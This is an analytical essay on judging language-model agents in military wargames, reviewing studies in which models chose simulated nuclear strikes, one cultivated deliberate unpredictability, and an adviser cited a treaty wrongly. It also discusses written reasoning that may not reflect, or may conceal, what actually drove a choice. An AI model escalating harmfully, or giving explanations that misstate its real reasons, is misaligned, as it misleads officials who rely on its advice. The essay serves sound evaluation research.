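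The prompt probably accounts for much of this restraint. It included a scoring formula with a penalty for escalation, and it gave Russian institutions numerical weights without describing how Vladimir Putin makes decisions. Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader, with triggers such as a perceived humiliation. That would probably make the AI's conduct look more Russian to the specialists. But if the designers write in a violent response to humiliation, the same response from the AI is not independent evidence about Russia. It only shows what follows from the designers' view of Russia, which can still be worth exploring.

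The expert verdict is also limited because it covers one game, and the reviewers knew that an AI had played Russia. Reviewers who expect a machine to be logical may see logic in whatever it does. A stronger design would have human specialists on Russia play the same turns, without telling the reviewers which moves were the specialists' and which were the AI's. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate.

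### Matching choices or matching thought

One simple standard for using a language model as a stand-in for officials is that its choices should match theirs across enough cases, however it arrives at them. This standard is attractive because anyone with data on the officials' choices can check it. But a match covers only the conditions that have been tested, and nobody has data on how leaders behave in a nuclear war.

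Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should judge simulated people on their reasoning as well as on whether their behaviour is plausible. An agent should hold beliefs that an observer can trace, and it should revise them when someone changes an assumption. They imagine a town meeting on compulsory flood insurance, in which agents representing renters, planners, and rural and coastal residents all settle on the same subsidy. Each agent mentions "equity" or "resilience", but none mentions the tenants who might lose their homes. A policymaker would see a consensus that no group had reasoned its way to. The harmonious teams that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated look like a real case of this problem.

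One objection is that people also invent reasons after they have decided, so an agent that does so may be realistic. Li and colleagues reply that a person's justification, however flawed, still draws on that person's memories, values and ideas about cause and effect. They want an agent to be able to show how someone comes to hold contradictory views and what would resolve the contradiction, but they don't require it to be perfectly consistent.

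That reply leaves open how to find out what an agent's text draws on. Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text is not a sufficient explanation unless someone has verified it by other means. They propose rewriting or removing steps, training a second model to recognise text that didn't influence the answer, and altering the internal activity associated with each step. The same doubt applies to the more structured agents that Li and colleagues favour. A developer could give Corland's agent an explicit diagram of its beliefs about Vesk, and the agent could still choose an order without using it. The developer could test for this by changing a belief in the diagram and checking whether the order changes.

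These standards suit different questions. An agent whose choices match people's is good enough to estimate how often officials would pick a blockade in an exercise like those already on record. Predicting their response to a treaty that doesn't exist yet requires more, because a model that matches past choices for the wrong reasons may predict badly when the situation changes. An analyst should then compare how people and agents respond to several changes, as Lamparth and colleagues did, and test whether the agent's stated reasons predict its responses. Reading the reasons and finding them humanlike doesn't meet either standard.

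### Agents as advisers

A language model that advises officials has to give similar advice when an official asks the same question again, and the official has to be able to check what it says. It doesn't have to resemble a human official.

The experiments with the carrier group show that instructions can easily have effects an official might not expect. In one comparison, Lamparth and colleagues ran the simulation with and without the president's three priorities, which were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. With the priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, and GPT-4 became 24 points less likely to choose each of two of the options for holding fire. That may be a fair reading of the orders, since protecting Americans came first. But a president who had asked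 the team to avoid escalation might be surprised to learn that the instructions as a whole made it more aggressive. A ministry should test an adviser with the instructions it will actually use, and compare the results with runs without them.

Officials can check facts in an adviser's text even if the text isn't faithful. In the Arctic wargame, the AI justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing SOLAS, a 1974 treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. A gamemaster had only lightly checked its output for obvious errors. An adviser that makes mistakes like these needs a specialist to check its claims before anyone acts on them.

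Barez and colleagues give a medical example of how unfaithful reasoning text can still be useful. A model may recognise a disease because the case resembles others in its training data, and then explain the diagnosis from textbook knowledge. A doctor can still use the explanation to verify the diagnosis. But Barez and colleagues warn that such an explanation can also conceal a bias that affects the next patient. An official can catch bad arguments and false facts by checking each piece of advice, but finding an influence that pushes all the advice in one direction requires testing how changes to the input affect the advice across many cases.

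The attachés and specialists' more basic complaint was that the AI's explanations contained too little information. The prompt had required only two or three sentences of strategic rationale and a line for each Russian institution. The resulting text mostly described what a move would achieve, not why the AI preferred it to the alternatives. Wolfe proposes a fuller record each turn, listing the options the AI considered, why it rejected those it didn't choose, and how its choice serves its objective.

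A record like that would give an official more to examine. Wolfe also expects it to show where the model is reasoning well and where it only sounds coherent, but a longer rationale can't show that by itself, because a model can produce a list of rejected options as easily as a single reason. Wolfe's proposal to record the AI's objective before the first turn is a more promising check, because evaluators can compare every later move with that objective.

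### Nuclear use in 95 percent of games

The results of a study of how AI systems behave have to hold for the system someone will deploy, with its instructions, tools and choice of actions, but the agents studied don't have to resemble people. Payne makes several claims about how the models behave in the simulated nuclear crises, and those about actions need different evidence from those about reasons.

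The most widely quoted result is that 95 percent of games, or 20 out of 21, included tactical nuclear use. Payne counted a game if either side reached 450 on the ladder of options. "Limited Nuclear Use" has that score, but the higher scores include a "Strategic Nuclear Threat" at 850 and a "Final Nuclear Warning" at 950, and neither involves firing a weapon. According to an appendix, models apparently made such threats three times when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. Accidents could also have moved a model past 450. The models did choose nuclear strikes in a number of games, but a firm percentage requires recounting with only the strikes they chose.

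The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost troops and weapons in nuclear combat, but the published rules contain no penalty for killing civilians. In one scenario, the leader was briefed that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another, that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason but all options must be considered.

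The actions show that these three models would use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded escalation and sometimes recommended it. This is useful to know because someone might have expected the models to refuse. The actions don't give a rate for crises in general. If we treat the 21 games as a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about 76 to nearly 100 percent, but that interval applies only to more games of the kind Payne played.

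The Arctic wargame had different rules and a different result. Its prompt penalised escalation, and the AI never even threatened to use nuclear weapons. The model, the crisis and the length of the game also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that the scoring changed the result. It is still a good reason to describe the rules when quoting the 95 percent.

### The missing concessions

Payne also reports that no model chose any of the eight options below zero on the ladder, which run from "Minimal Concession" to "Complete Surrender". Payne presents this as evidence that the models never chose accommodation or withdrawal, and calls it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

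The conclusion depends partly on where zero falls on the ladder. The option at zero is "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to their positions before the crisis. The models chose it 45 times, about 7 percent of their decisions. Most people would call that a withdrawal, and arguably a bigger one than the symbolic gesture that scores −5. The models never saw the scores, so they couldn't have known that only the gesture counted as a concession. It would be more accurate to say that the models sometimes pulled back to where they had started but never gave up anything further.

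Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for models to escalate than to give in, or that the models may have treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation. The rules and briefings provide a simpler explanation. A side that conceded lost ground to any opponent that acted more forcefully. The alliance scenario warned that backing down would lead other countries to defect, and the scenarios about rising and declining powers warned that it would bring challenges from around the world. None of the seven scenarios described anything a leader could gain by compromising.

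If the rules and briefings explain why the models made no concessions, the models should start making them once a concession can benefit them, for example because the opponent returns it or an ally rewards it. If training is the cause, they should keep refusing. An analyst could test this by changing the rule and the relevant sentences of the briefing separately and replaying the same turns. Until someone does that, the absence of concessions is evidence only of how the models behave in this game. Even there, concessions could occur in up to about 13 percent of similar games, because 21 games without one are too few to rule that out.

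### GPT-5.2 and the deadlines

Payne's third claim is that deadlines turned GPT-5.2 from a passive player into a ruthless one. The change in its actions was large.

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action per game | 175 | 900 |
| Average action | 78 | 200 |

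GPT-5.2 clearly behaved differently in the two groups of games, but the difference in wins is the weakest evidence of this. A difference that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 faced a different mix of opponents in each group. The difference in how often it reached 450 would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Accidents produced both of its actions at 1000, which raised some of the other figures, but its own choices in those games were still 725 and 950.

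That doesn't show that the deadline was responsible. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the study can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the briefing. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts of power, while those with deadlines were about a race for minerals, an expected first strike, the survival of the government and a military standoff. Several of the games with deadlines also threatened the leader with destruction, which could make a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

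The race for minerals is the scenario that best supports Payne's interpretation. Its briefing doesn't mention nuclear weapons or national destruction, yet GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both games it played in this scenario. But according to the briefing, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything, so the all-or-nothing prize could have led GPT-5.2 to use the weapons.

Another game suggests that a final turn isn't enough to cause the change. The open-ended games also had a 40-turn limit, which the models knew about. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, one side slowly lost territory until turn 40, but neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. This is only one game, and the prompt may have drawn less attention to the limit, but the result fits the possibility that the stakes attached to a deadline matter more than the deadline itself.

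A direct test would add a 15-turn deadline to the alliance scenario and remove it from the minerals scenario, leaving the rest of each briefing unchanged. Payne may already have some of the data. The appendix lists the minerals scenario only among those with deadlines, but two footnotes quote GPT-5.2 from a "Resource Crisis" game, one on turn 40 and the other labelled "open-ended". If a version without the deadline exists, comparing it with the 15-turn version would be more informative than comparing the group of scenarios with deadlines to the group without.

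### What the quoted reasons add

On turn 15 of a minerals game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind, that it had no later turn in which to recover, and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a limited nuclear strike. Payne takes this as a sign that the deadline had made its reasoning and behaviour consistent.

The passage makes the deadline only slightly more likely as an explanation. Like Corland's agent with its Friday deadline, GPT-5.2 may have mentioned turn 15 mainly because it was in the briefing.

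Gemini's text has a similar problem. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that deliberately cultivated a reputation for unpredictability, and reports that it treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. But the simulation's own profile of one of the two leaders calls him unpredictable and describes his style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase word for word when it wrote that it used its style intentionally as a tool. It may have been playing its assigned part more thoroughly than the other models did. Swapping the two leaders' profiles would show how much of the talk about madness comes from the profile, and whether the profile affects Gemini's actions or only its words. It may well affect only its words, since pacifists and sociopaths made much the same choices in the Taiwan crisis.

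One of Payne's appendices asks whether the models' rationales inform their decisions. It reports no experiment that altered or removed a rationale. It relies instead on the order in which the models wrote things and on three patterns in the results:

- Claude was the best forecaster and won the most games. But a model that understands the game well may both forecast and play well, even if its written forecast has no effect on its move. Claude also lost four of its six games with deadlines.
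- Claude wrote that it would threaten all-out nuclear war but not start one, and it never did start one. However, it gave some of these explanations in the same response as the action, and a model can easily describe a limit that comes from habit or training.
- The gaps between signals and actions followed regular patterns. A fixed tendency to go further than announced would also produce a regular pattern.

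The appendix also presents evidence against a connection between reasoning and behaviour. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its position as deteriorating and still chose restraint. The two may be consistent, because a leader can know they are losing and still think that a nuclear war would be worse. Payne leaves the question to research on models' internal activity, but rerunning saved turns with altered text could settle much of it.

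Lamparth and colleagues came closer to testing this. They varied how much discussion the models wrote before choosing, from none to several blocks of about 350 words. With more discussion, the choices became more aggressive and closer to the experts' on that measure. The researchers concluded that the models weren't simply writing a discussion to fit a choice they had already made. The experiment shows that asking for a discussion changed the choices, but not that the arguments in it mattered, since the researchers didn't try irrelevant text of the same length. Their measure of aggression also needs careful interpretation, because it treats 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence abroad, and the models chose more options when they wrote more.

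Payne's transcripts are good evidence that the models can write fluently about deception, reputation and risk, and that they differ in how they do it, but weak evidence that a model escalated because of what it wrote. Claims about the models' "machine psychology" depend on that causal link as much as on how the models write.

### The model, its training or the game

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, discuss the wargames in which models avoided escalation until one side received an explicit objective. They note that people have explained AI escalation in at least three ways. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in another essay, attribute it to the text that models learn from, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect that it comes from the design of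 the game, especially whether the game gives players a goal.

Their own games can't settle the question because they ran each of the three versions only a few times. The games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The players wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, and at first they set their own goals. If the moves were free in all three versions, the lack of a menu can't explain why nuclear use began in the third, but it could still explain part of the difference from Payne's results.

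Payne's data also suggest that models can differ in how readily they escalate, even in a game that rewards escalation. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat of strategic nuclear war, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond the lowest nuclear option. The rules were the same, so the difference came either from the models or from chance.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of these causes. It would use one fixed version of one model in a single scenario, and vary whether the player chooses from a menu and whether the game supplies the goal, giving four combinations. With 100 runs of each, a rise in nuclear use from 20 to 40 percent would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The experiment would also show whether an explicit goal leads to escalation only when the menu offers nuclear options. League and Dawson conclude that if the game's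 design turns out to be the cause, the earlier studies measured the test rather than the models.

More runs can't correct a fault that all the runs share. League and Dawson compare this to reweighing meat while the butcher's thumb is on the scale, which gives the same wrong weight. To find such a fault, researchers need to compare the model with something outside it. League and Dawson suggest mathematically optimal play, historical crises and human players, and accept that none of these is a complete solution.

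A model playing through a historical crisis may recite history instead of responding to the game. This apparently happened in a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened in the game so far. Recitation could also have influenced the decisions in Payne's Cold War setting. Payne replies that history alone is unlikely to have determined the models' choices, because they behaved very differently from one another under the same historical framing. But different models might recite different parts of the historical record. Moving the same military situation to an unfamiliar setting would be a more direct test.

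Applying any of these results to a deployed system is also difficult in practice because providers can update a model during a study. League and Dawson therefore recommend that researchers either work closely with a provider or use a model stored on their own machines. A stored model stays the same, but it may not be the one that officials use. If it isn't, researchers would have to run some of the same crises on the officials' system, with its real instructions and any human review that normally comes before an action.

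### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each kind of claim. Every claim also requires a record of the exact model, instructions and settings.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent chose this action. | A log that separates the agent's order from accidents and other later changes |
| The agent usually does this in this situation. | Many runs from the same starting point, with the full distribution of decisions |
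| The agent never does this. | Enough independent runs to make the upper bound acceptably low; no number of runs can prove "never" |
| A deadline makes the agent escalate. | Repeated runs of briefings that differ only in the deadline |
| The written reasoning affected the decision. | Reruns with the reasoning changed or removed, compared with reruns that contain irrelevant text of the same length |
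| The agent escalated for the reason it gave. | An input test of that reason and of the likely alternatives |
| Human officials would act this way. | Human players in the same scenario, who respond to changes in it as the agent does |
| Human officials would act this way for these reasons. | The same comparison with human players, plus evidence that the agent's stated reasons predict its choices and that the officials give similar reasons |
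| Officials can rely on the agent's advice. | Similar advice when they repeat or reword the question, independent checks of its facts, and input tests for hidden influences |
| The deployed system will behave this way. | Tests of that version with its real instructions, tools and human review, repeated after every update |
| AI systems in general behave this way. | The same result from several developers' models under several sets of rules |
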